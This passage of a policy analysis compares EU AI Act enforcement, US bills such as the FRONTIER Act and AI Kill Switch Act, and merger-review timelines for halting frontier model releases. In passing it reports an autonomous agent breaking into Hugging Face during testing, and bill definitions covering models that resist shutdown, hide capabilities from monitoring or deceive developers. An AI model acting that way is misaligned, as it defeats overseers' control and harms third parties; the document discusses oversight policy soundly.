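The Commission can begin by demanding documents. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The evaluators can ask for access through the developer's API, or for the source code. So the Commission does not have to rely on a competitor's report, as the Commerce Department apparently did in June.

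Under Article 93 the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments offered there legally binding, much as it does with concessions in a merger review. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal or recall, although these are harsher measures, and requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, but the Act does not explicitly require it.

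The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum is €150 million, compared with €500 million for closing a merger without permission. A developer whose model earned more than the fine in a few weeks might be tempted to keep selling it while it disputed the request. Developers can also be fined for withholding access from evaluators or giving the Commission incorrect information, which is the kind of penalty Kingspan paid.

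This is the agency-prohibition structure without the waiting period. The Commission gathers the evidence and decides, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A lawsuit would not by itself suspend a recall, just as Booking's lawsuit did not suspend the prohibition of its deal. Judges could change the amount of a fine but could only uphold or annul a recall.

Under the merger regulation, the Commission has a deadline, and a merger counts as approved if the Commission does not decide in time. The AI Act has neither rule, so a model can stay on the market and the Commission can still open an evaluation a year later. A developer can release a model sooner than a merging company can close its deal, but it never receives an approval it can rely on.

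By December 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, less time than it spends on a full merger review and too short for it to have a settled practice for AI models. Much of the early work may also not become public, because a structured dialogue can end with commitments and no recall or fine. As designed, the powers address some of the complaints about the Fable 5 order. The Act is public, it names the authority in charge, and it gives a developer the right to reply before the Commission imposes a fine.

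The lack of a waiting period matters most for open weights, because a recall would come too late. The Commission would have to act between the notification and the release. It may have time, because a model can pass the training threshold weeks or months before the developer publishes it. But developers can withdraw or recall only what they have already released, and it is debatable whether the power to "restrict" a model covers one that is not yet available.

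## Who should be able to stop a release: the proposals before the US Congress

The EU's AI Act lets an agency withdraw a model, and judges review the decision afterwards. Congress has not yet decided whether an agency or a judge should have that power. By early December 2026, House members had introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary halt a model, senators were negotiating a third measure, and Anthropic was circulating a draft that would leave the decision to a judge. Neither House bill makes developers wait before releasing a model, and the published accounts of the other two proposals don't mention a waiting period. Without one, officials would have to notice the danger themselves or rely on someone to report it.

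### Nearly the same test, two different deciders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

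Anthropic's draft uses the same figures. The draft is private, and the public knows it only through Politico, which obtained a copy, and through summaries such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would also give the job to the Commerce Department, send disputes to the federal district court in Washington, require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

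Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped models. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes, such as extortion, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The secretary could therefore act against a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, no judge could stop that model, however strong the evidence.

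The two proposals differ mainly in who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary signs an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department has to ask a judge for the order. Both use the same department, court and damage threshold, so comparing them is almost like comparing how the European Commission and the FTC would handle the same case. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't cover how sure the judge would have to be or how quickly they would have to rule. Under ordinary federal procedure, the model would stay available until the judge ordered otherwise.

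### Forty-five days without a judge

Suppose the secretary believes a new model could help amateurs attack power grids, and serves an order on its developer on 1 March. At this stage, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must first let the developer respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.

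The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary can pick an official to run the hearing. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until 15 April. It can end sooner if the developer asks for a hearing quickly, because it lapses seven days after the secretary's decision unless a final order replaces it.

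A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, until 14 July in this example, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.

No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in Washington, where the judge must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so a judge who would have reached a different conclusion may still have to uphold it.

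An official could therefore impose a provisional order, let it lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, and a hold of that length could begin and end before the bill allowed a judge to review it. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, which would prevent repeated short holds.

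Forty-five days is also a long time in this market. A developer losing $20 million a day would lose $900 million, so a full suspension would be worth its cost only if officials thought $1 billion of damage was at least 90% likely. Larger potential damage would lower that threshold, as would a narrower order. The bill encourages narrower orders by letting the secretary restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access.

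The bill is still a large improvement on what happened in June. Commerce never published its reasons for the Fable 5 order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish every final order, with redactions for secrets and security, and send Congress even provisional orders within three days. An order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the suspension.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have reason to want this, because Commerce said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" when it lifted the Fable 5 controls (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But this limit would apply only when such a risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. The June letter cited possible use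 by foreign military intelligence services, so a future secretary might use export law again on that ground. Anthropic's draft contains a similar bar on other agencies, though only its text would show whether it has the same gap.

### Who would tell the secretary

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed evaluator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the evaluator could see the company's unredacted records at any time. This requirement is the bill's closest equivalent to a merger filing, because the evaluator could warn the Commerce Department about a model before its release.

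Smaller developers would mostly report on themselves. They could publish the required safety report on the day they released the model, which would be too late to stop an open-weight release. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and would cover modified versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the file and was working alone. The evaluator's warning therefore matters most for smaller developers, which would not be required to have an evaluator.

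Anthropic's draft would similarly let developers pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today. The draft is based on the company's June policy framework, which, according to Baker Botts, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or who spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company that published a dangerous model could fall outside the scheme.

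### A kill switch for models already in use

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

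The secretary could use this power only after a "covered incident". One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The other kinds require no damage. The secretary could act if a model resisted a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its capabilities or actions from monitoring, or entered a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that last category could include a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files while trying to tidy them. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so a small mistake shouldn't lead to a shutdown, but the secretary decides what is proportionate.

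The homeland security secretary could not use this power on the basis of a warning alone, so it would not have applied in June, when officials had a report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards but no incident had followed from it. The bill would not stop a first release, because it covers only systems that companies already offer to others. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, Fable 5 would have been exempt throughout 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. The phrase might instead mean AI systems of that size in general. The department could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

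The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. A court might find that the exclusion stops applying once an agent leaves the test and attacks a real company. Even so, the model was not available to customers. The FRONTIER Act does cover development and internal use, but the secretary would have to show a risk of catastrophe on a much larger scale. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, responded to the incident by seeking new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language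 to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

A company that received a shutdown order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. A missed deadline would therefore help the government, whereas in merger law it usually helps the company. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the secretary to lift it when the danger ends.

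Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million a day for each violation, but it also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. Both penalties are heavier in practice than the EU's, because they grow daily. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with €5 billion in turnover is €150 million, which a penalty of $20 million a day would pass in under two weeks.

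### The Senate talks and the proposed bans

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Nobody had published a text when Stan described the talks in September, relaying a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people close to the discussions. Under the bill as reported, developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the block in federal court.

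If those accounts are right, the Senate draft would follow the agency-prohibition structure, since the company would have to sue. But the negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have, and they were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Who runs the tests could matter as much as how much power the government has, because if developers ran them, officials deciding whether to block a release would depend on the company's own evidence. Klobuchar has said that any deal must require developers to work with government experts.

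A few members want Congress to make the decision itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a ban would avoid the argument over how much harm a model might do, much as Senator Warren's merger bill would have done with its size limits. Someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers. The bill's criteria include whether a system can speed up AI research and whether it can keep running when a person tries to shut it down, and developers would dispute both.

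| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who decides | What the government must show | While the developer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The model stays available | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from three named causes | The model stays available until the judge orders a halt |
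| FRONTIER Act | The model stays available; an order lapses after 45 days, or 90 if final | The commerce secretary | The same figures with more causes; a preliminary determination is enough for the first order | The order stays in force unless a judge suspends it; judges generally can't review the first order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model stays available; an order has no end date | The homeland security secretary | That a covered incident has already happened | The order stays in force |
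| Senate negotiators' draft | Undisclosed | The government | That the model is unsafe; details undecided | The developer can sue; the effect on the block is undisclosed |

None of these proposals is a mixed structure, because none makes an agency's hold depend on a judge's approval. The 30-day limit in the Atlantic Council essay comes closer, but officials could extend the hold by producing new evidence, without going to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes to become a mixed structure. Congress could keep the hearing, records and written reasons but let the provisional order lapse unless a judge extended it. The secretary could still act within the hour, but a judge would have to approve any long hold.

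### The argument for a judge, and the company that is making it

Baker Botts says Anthropic's framework tries to guard against the gravest risks without stifling innovation. Anthropic can also point to its experience with the Fable 5 order. If Commerce had needed a judge in June, it would have had to put its case in writing that evening.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic would be writing the rules for its own regulation. That is a fair reason to read the draft suspiciously, especially its narrow list of dangers. It is a less persuasive objection to the draft's provision for a judge, because merging companies, banks and most other defendants already get a judge before the government can stop them for long, and Anthropic's competitors would get the same protection.

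Critics also call the bar too high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That comparison isn't quite right, because the draft's test is whether a future disaster is foreseeable, and a small incident can be evidence that it is. The same complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay, objects that under that bill the government can "see a lot" but "still only act on large events". For example, developers would have to report a model that deceived them in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if it had done no harm, but the secretary could halt that model only by finding that a catastrophe was a present or impending risk.

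The threshold is harder to meet in front of a judge, though. An official can conclude from test results that a $1 billion attack is foreseeable, and under the House bill a court would ask only whether that conclusion was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade the judge. The judge in the Edwards heart-valve case had a record of what two rivals had done, but a judge asked to stop a release would have to rule on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A high threshold combined with a sceptical judge could leave the government with a power it can almost never use, and critics have a stronger case against the combination than against either part alone.

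### The argument for an official, and the missing checks

In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and Moran presents the bill as compatible with progress and a way to make sure people can still control what they build. They have a good point about timing. An agent that is attacking other companies' computers can do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare a filing, and an official who can give the developer a binding order by telephone doesn't have to wait for a court. Even a temporary court order, which a judge can issue within a day, may come too late.

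This argument supports a power to act immediately, but it doesn't justify letting the order last for months without a judge, or giving it no end date, as Lieu's bill does. A shutdown would also hurt customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government turns it off. The bill does require officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and to consider having companies switch to backup systems or earlier versions. Legion LegalTech, which built its product on Fable 5, might have welcomed such a rule in June.

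The second argument for an agency is that it employs people who understand the tests. This expertise matters because even evaluators find the newest models hard to assess. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the secretary to follow the experts' advice. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can act without that official's agreement. A provisional order doesn't require a technical assessment. A politician therefore makes the decision, and the first court to review it must largely defer to that politician's judgment.

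Any law that passed soon would give this power first to President Trump's cabinet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats opened an inquiry that month into whether Nvidia shares linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had influenced his decisions. The inquiry illustrates the problem, though it is not a finding against him. A secretary who halts one company's model helps its competitors and moves share prices, and people will ask why he did it. Under either House bill, the secretary would answer that question himself, and a court might examine his answer weeks later or never.

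Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can fairly reply that it contains more checks than any other power the government could now use against a model. The developer sees the evidence, the secretary must prove the case at a hearing, and orders expire. Those checks would probably have shortened the Fable 5 hold or at least led to an explanation of it. The hearing is the weakest of them, because the secretary who issued the order can choose who runs it. The European Commission's hearing officers, by contrast, come from outside the department that investigated.

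### Where the proposals stood in early December

In November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals. Lieu wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027, and told Bloomberg Government that it could be done in the weeks after the election. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he would be better placed to push the bill in the next Congress if it failed.

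The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in its field. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to her 19 November summary, the new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had not published the new text by 26 November.

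The sponsors disagreed mainly over state law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents a single national standard as one of the bill's main purposes, while Lieu has said that he would reject federal rules that stopped states from going further. Who may halt a model got much less public attention, although the Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act take opposite approaches to it.

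The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. To enact any of these proposals without him, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

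## How fast each structure can decide

The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for a judge to decide a developer's lawsuit, and nobody knows how long such a case would take. Merger cases are the nearest guide, because the authorities and several law firms have tracked how long they last.

A system can be fast at stopping a dangerous release, at clearing a safe one, or at reaching a final decision, and it can be fast at one of these and slow at another.

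### Stopping a dangerous release

The American and European systems both use a waiting period that holds back a merger before any official has read the file, so they start out equally fast. They differ if officials still object when the wait ends, because only the American officials then need a judge to stop the merger. Unless the agency has asked for more information, the American wait ends at 11:59 pm on the 30th day, as Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026) explain in the American chapter of *Merger Control 2026*.

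A judge can act quickly, as when the FTC got a restraining order against Edwards the day after it sued. The Commerce Department acted faster in June. By a customer's account, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the order on Fable 5. The extra speed matters if a hosted model is already helping someone attack a hospital's computers. Even 90 minutes is too slow for open weights, so a general waiting period would do more to stop dangerous releases in time than letting an official, rather than a judge, block them.

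### Letting a safe release go ahead

Most mergers are harmless, and both systems let most of them through at the first stage. In the year to September 2025, companies reported 1,944 deals that the American agencies had the power to investigate in depth. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies sent a second request in 41 of them (2.1%), and the rest could close when the first wait ended. The European Commission counts 395 first-stage clearances in 2024, five of them with conditions, and three new in-depth reviews. According to its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), it adopted 88% of its 2025 merger decisions under a simplified procedure for deals that plainly raise no problem.

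These percentages are too optimistic for AI. Frontier models are few and each is important, so they resemble the largest mergers more than the average one. The agencies opened at least an initial investigation into ten of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion reported to them that year, and sent a second request in four. An AI agency might well want a long review of half the models it saw.

The wait for a harmless deal also depends on who runs the agency. Companies can ask the American agencies to end the waiting period early. In fiscal 2020 the agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests. From 2022 to 2024, after the Biden administration had halted the practice, they granted 8 of 2,983. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911. Congress had not changed the deadline, and the agencies could legally let the full 30 days run. A release-hold law could avoid this by specifying the test results that automatically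 end the wait.

The few deals that officials investigate wait much longer. The best figures for these come from law firms, which choose which cases to count. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) reports that significant American investigations that ended in 2025 lasted an average of 12.3 months from the deal's announcement, a record. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that before 2015 the average was regularly under eight months. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). None of these figures includes time in court.

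The European Commission finished only two in-depth merger reviews in 2025. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) identifies them as Liberty Media's purchase of Dorna, which runs the MotoGP motorcycle races, and Mars's purchase of the snack maker Kellanova. The Commission cleared both without conditions, so it had delayed two deals that it concluded were harmless. By Dechert's count, the two deals took an average of 15.5 months from announcement to decision.

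Only 7.1 of those months fell within the formal review. The companies spent the other 8.4 months preparing the filing and discussing drafts with officials, before the Commission's deadline started to run. The Commission also paused the deadline in both cases. In the nine cases that it settled in the first stage in 2025 by accepting concessions, the companies spent an average of ten months in these preliminary talks, before a review that can last at most 35 working days. A strict deadline can shorten the formal review while lengthening the talks that precede it. If Congress gave an AI agency 30 days, officials would probably suggest that developers delay filing.

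### Getting a final answer

Once an American agency sues, a ruling usually takes between six and nine months. Since 2015 the average time from complaint to decision has been 190 days for the FTC and 251 for the Justice Department, according to Dechert. Of the suits the agencies filed in 2025, two had reached a ruling by late January 2026. The Edwards case took 157 days, and the FTC's failed attempt to stop a private equity firm from buying Surmodics, a maker of medical-device coatings, took 250. When the FTC asked for a permanent injunction against Henkel, Dechert's lawyers warned that seeking one could make the FTC's cases as slow as the Justice Department's. The Henkel case took 242 days, close to the Justice Department's average.

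Dechert advises companies that want to be able to fight a U.S. lawsuit to allow 10 months for the investigation and another 6 to 12 for court, or 16 to 22 months in total. The European Commission's in-depth reviews averaged 22.5 months in 2024 and 15.5 in 2025. So a company that resists to the end waits about as long for a binding decision from an American judge as for one from the Commission.

In Europe, a company that wants a judge to rule on an agency's prohibition has to bring a new case. The General Court closed its cases in 16.0 months on average in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*. That figure counts 404 nearly identical pension lawsuits as one case, and without the adjustment the average is 18.9 months. Both averages cover every kind of dispute, including hundreds of trademark cases,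 which are a poor guide to how long a merger case takes, and Booking waited 33 months for its ruling.

An appeal on points of law adds more time. The Court of Justice took an average of 16.7 months per case in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). At that pace, an appeal by Booking would end in early 2028, more than six years after it announced the deal. In September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had had no power to review the purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail by Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, as Elliott and colleagues recount. The ruling came almost exactly two years after the Commission prohibited the deal, and Illumina had already spun Grail off.

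The General Court has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, with shorter written arguments and priority over other work. Tetra Laval used it in 2002 and won in about nine months. That is fast for the General Court, but an American judge would usually have ruled on the merger by then, and the parties would have needed only that one lawsuit.

### Why only one of them has a deadline

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires judges to deal quickly with an agency's request for a preliminary injunction, but it sets no deadline. A deadline has force only if the law also sets a consequence for missing it. The Commission can no longer prohibit a merger if it misses its deadline. Under a similar rule for judges, one side would win because the judge was slow, whatever the evidence.

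Congress also had less need to set a deadline, because American officials have to get to court before the companies close, while the Commission faces no such pressure. In practice, American companies relieve much of that pressure by agreeing to a restraining order that lasts until the ruling. After that, everyone's main reason to finish quickly is the merger contract's expiry date.

A European prohibition stays in force during a lawsuit because, under the EU treaties, suing over a decision does not suspend it. In merger law, this stops a company from suing, closing the deal the next day and leaving the judges to break up the merged business years later. But the company bears the harm of a slow ruling, even when it was right.

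### A 30-day hold, day by day

AI developers have less time than merging companies. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2026 that the median model spent about seven weeks at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

The following case is invented, but its durations come from merger practice, the ordinary federal rules on restraining orders and the ten-day agency hold discussed earlier. Suppose every developer must notify the government of a new frontier model and then wait 30 days to release it. One developer notifies on day 0 and hopes to launch on day 30. Its model would be the best available for seven weeks, until a rival subject to the same wait releases a better one on day 79. On day 30 the government objects because one test suggests that the model can write working attacks on hospital networks.

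| Day | Court-injunction structure | Agency-prohibition structure | Mixed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | The agency sues and asks for a restraining order; without one, the developer can release at midnight | The agency opens an in-depth review, and the hold continues | The agency orders a ten-day hold and takes the case to a judge |
| 31 | The judge grants the order, or refuses it and the developer releases | The hold continues | The hold continues |
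| 40 | The restraining order is in force | The hold continues | The judge extends the hold, or the developer releases |
| 59 | The order can last no longer without the developer's consent, so the judge has to rule on a preliminary injunction | The hold continues | Any extended hold continues |
| 79 | The rival releases a better model | The rival releases a better model | The rival releases a better model |
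| 156 | The case continues if the judge has blocked the release or the developer has agreed to wait | The review reaches its limit of 90 working days, and the agency clears the model or prohibits it | The case continues if the judge has extended the hold |
| 220 | The judge rules, at the FTC's average pace | If the agency prohibited the model, the developer is suing | The judge rules, at the FTC's average pace |
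| 643 | The case is over, apart from any appeal | The first judgment arrives, at the General Court's average pace | The case is over, apart from any appeal |

Under the court structure, how soon the judge rules, and on how much evidence, depends almost entirely on whether the developer consents to a longer restraining order. Merging companies nearly always do, but this developer has a seven-week lead over its rival and would lose all of it by consenting. If it refuses, the government has 29 days from filing the suit to a ruling on a preliminary injunction, while the FTC has had 131 days on average just to get to the start of a trial. The judge would have to decide on a few test results and whatever experts could say about them by then. With the developer's consent, the judge could rule more carefully, but only long after the rival's launch.

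The agency can be as careful as it likes, and it can decide before its deadline. The Commerce Department lifted the Fable 5 controls after 18 days, which would be day 48 in this example, because it was satisfied with a new safeguard. If officials stay unconvinced, the developer can't count on a decision until day 156, eleven weeks after the rival's release, or later if the agency stops the clock. A developer that then sued would get its first judgment on about day 430 if the case took as long as Tetra Laval, or day 1,165 if it took as long as Booking.

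The mixed structure guarantees that the developer will be before a judge by day 40, when it still has 39 days of its lead. But if a cautious judge extends the hold, the developer waits until day 220, as it would under the court structure.

A harmless model therefore has a good chance of reaching customers before day 79 if the case goes to a judge early. Under the agency structure, its chance depends on whether the officials who objected change their minds.

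### Does the delay decide the matter?

Henkel's 242 days is about five times as long as the median leading model keeps its lead, and even the Edwards case, at 157 days, lasted at least three times as long. By the end of a full trial, several other models would have overtaken the one before the judge. So the delay does decide the matter for a typical leading model, because its developer would probably withdraw it and work on the next one, much as merging companies abandon a deal after losing a preliminary injunction.

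That conclusion is too strong in some cases. A model can still earn money after it loses the top spot on an index. Customers keep paying for older models that are cheaper or already built into their products, and Legion LegalTech sued to get Fable 5 back because it had built its platform on it. The seven weeks are also a median, so half the leading models stayed at the top for longer. A developer with a six-month lead could reasonably wait for a proper hearing.

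The effect of a delay also depends on whether rivals have to wait. If every developer waits the same 30 days, all their releases move back a month and none falls behind the others. An objection to one model delays only its developer while rivals carry on. Developers in countries without a waiting period wouldn't be delayed in either case, so even a general wait could reduce American companies' lead.

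The short life of a model also weakens the case for a long hold. Suppose the government fears that a model can write attacks on hospitals, and on day 79 a rival releases a stronger model that can do the same. Keeping the first model off the market would then protect hospitals very little. Either officials should have objected to the rival's model too, or the danger was in the first developer's safeguards, which it could have improved in the meantime, as Anthropic did in June. In both cases the useful decisions come in the first few weeks. A final decision on day 220 would mostly help the next developer, which would learn what evidence a court accepts.

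### What would make the courts faster

Congress could order the courts to put these cases first, and judges have ruled within weeks in urgent disputes such as the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 and Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon. But in merger cases, waiting for a court date is only a small part of the delay. Dechert's figures since 2015 imply that about two-thirds of the time between complaint and ruling passes before the trial starts. In the Henkel case, it was 210 of 242 days. The parties spent those months on documents, depositions and expert reports, which the companies wanted as much as the government did.

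The EU's General Court in Luxembourg has a similar problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports that the General Court can now take up most cases as soon as they are ready, because it has cut its backlog to the lowest level since 2007. Much of the remaining delay comes from written argument and translation. An expedited docket for AI cases would have to limit the evidence as well as hold the hearing sooner.

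Evidence might be easier to limit in an AI case than in a merger case, because there is no market to define and the dispute may come down to one or two tests that both sides can rerun. The Justice Department is trying a similar approach with mergers. Under an optional process it announced in 2026, companies first hand over documents on the issues most likely to settle the matter, and about five weeks later the department decides whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation, according to Dechert. Five weeks from day 30 would be day 65, so even this fast track would use up most of the developer's lead. The developer would also have to hand over everything relevant at the start, which it has less reason to do if the results look bad.

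Specialist judges would save less time than their supporters may expect, because the hearing and the ruling are the short part of the process. They would not need to be taught how a model works, and they might be readier to rule on a short record. But the Commission's officials are specialists, and their formal reviews still took seven months. A specialist court also needs cases to learn from. The General Court has set aside chambers for trademark and staff disputes, of which it receives hundreds a year. It received only 12 new competition cases of any kind in 2025, and holds on AI models would presumably be rarer. The better argument for specialists is that they would make fewer mistakes when they had to rule in a hurry.

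An expiry date on an order limits how long a slow decision can hold up the developer, though it doesn't make anyone decide sooner. In the invented case, the FRONTIER Act's provisional order would run from day 30 to day 75, which would leave the developer four days in the lead. If the secretary then replaced it with a final order, which could last up to 90 more days, the lead would be gone. An expiry date therefore helps preserve a model's lead only if it falls well within seven weeks and officials can't renew the order themselves. The ten-day hold meets the first condition, and the need for a judge's approval meets the second.

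Officials who lose the power to renew would have a strong reason to gain time by asking developers to delay filing, as the Commission does with mergers. Congress could discourage this by starting the 30 days when the developer first gives the government access to the finished model, even if officials have not accepted the paperwork. The agency would then have less time to check a model that its developer had described badly, so the rule would also need to pause the 30 days when the developer withholds information, as EU merger law does.

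## Wrong blocks, wrong releases and who corrects them

Officials and judges who have to decide within a few weeks will make mistakes. They may block a safe model, which deprives its developer of sales and customers of a useful product, or allow a dangerous one, which harms people who neither made nor used it. A rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so lawmakers have to decide how much of each to tolerate.

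### How likely the harm has to be

Let p be the chance that a model would do serious harm if its developer released it now. Let H be the harm that a hold would avert, and D the cost of delaying a model that turns out to be safe. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of p × H. Holding it back costs D only if the model was safe, so the expected loss from a hold is (1 − p) × D. A hold is worth imposing when the loss from releasing is the larger of the two:

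p × H > (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D / (D + H)

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Richard Posner, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, used almost the same inequality to explain when a court should grant a preliminary injunction.

Suppose that delaying a safe model costs $10 million a day and that holding back a dangerous one would avert $1 billion in damage. A 30-day hold on a safe model costs $300 million, so the hold is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 300/1,300, or 0.23. A 240-day hold, about the length of the Henkel case, costs $2.4 billion, so the probability has to exceed 2,400/3,400, or 0.71.

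| Length of hold | Cost of delaying a safe model | Lowest p if the hold averts $1 billion | Lowest p if the hold averts $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $100 million | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | $300 million | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 100 days | $1 billion | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 240 days | $2.4 billion | 0.71 | 0.19 |

These thresholds are lower than those from the simpler sum used earlier for a ten-day hold because that sum counted lost sales as a cost even if the model was dangerous. D leaves out sales of a product that causes a disaster because they are not worth protecting.

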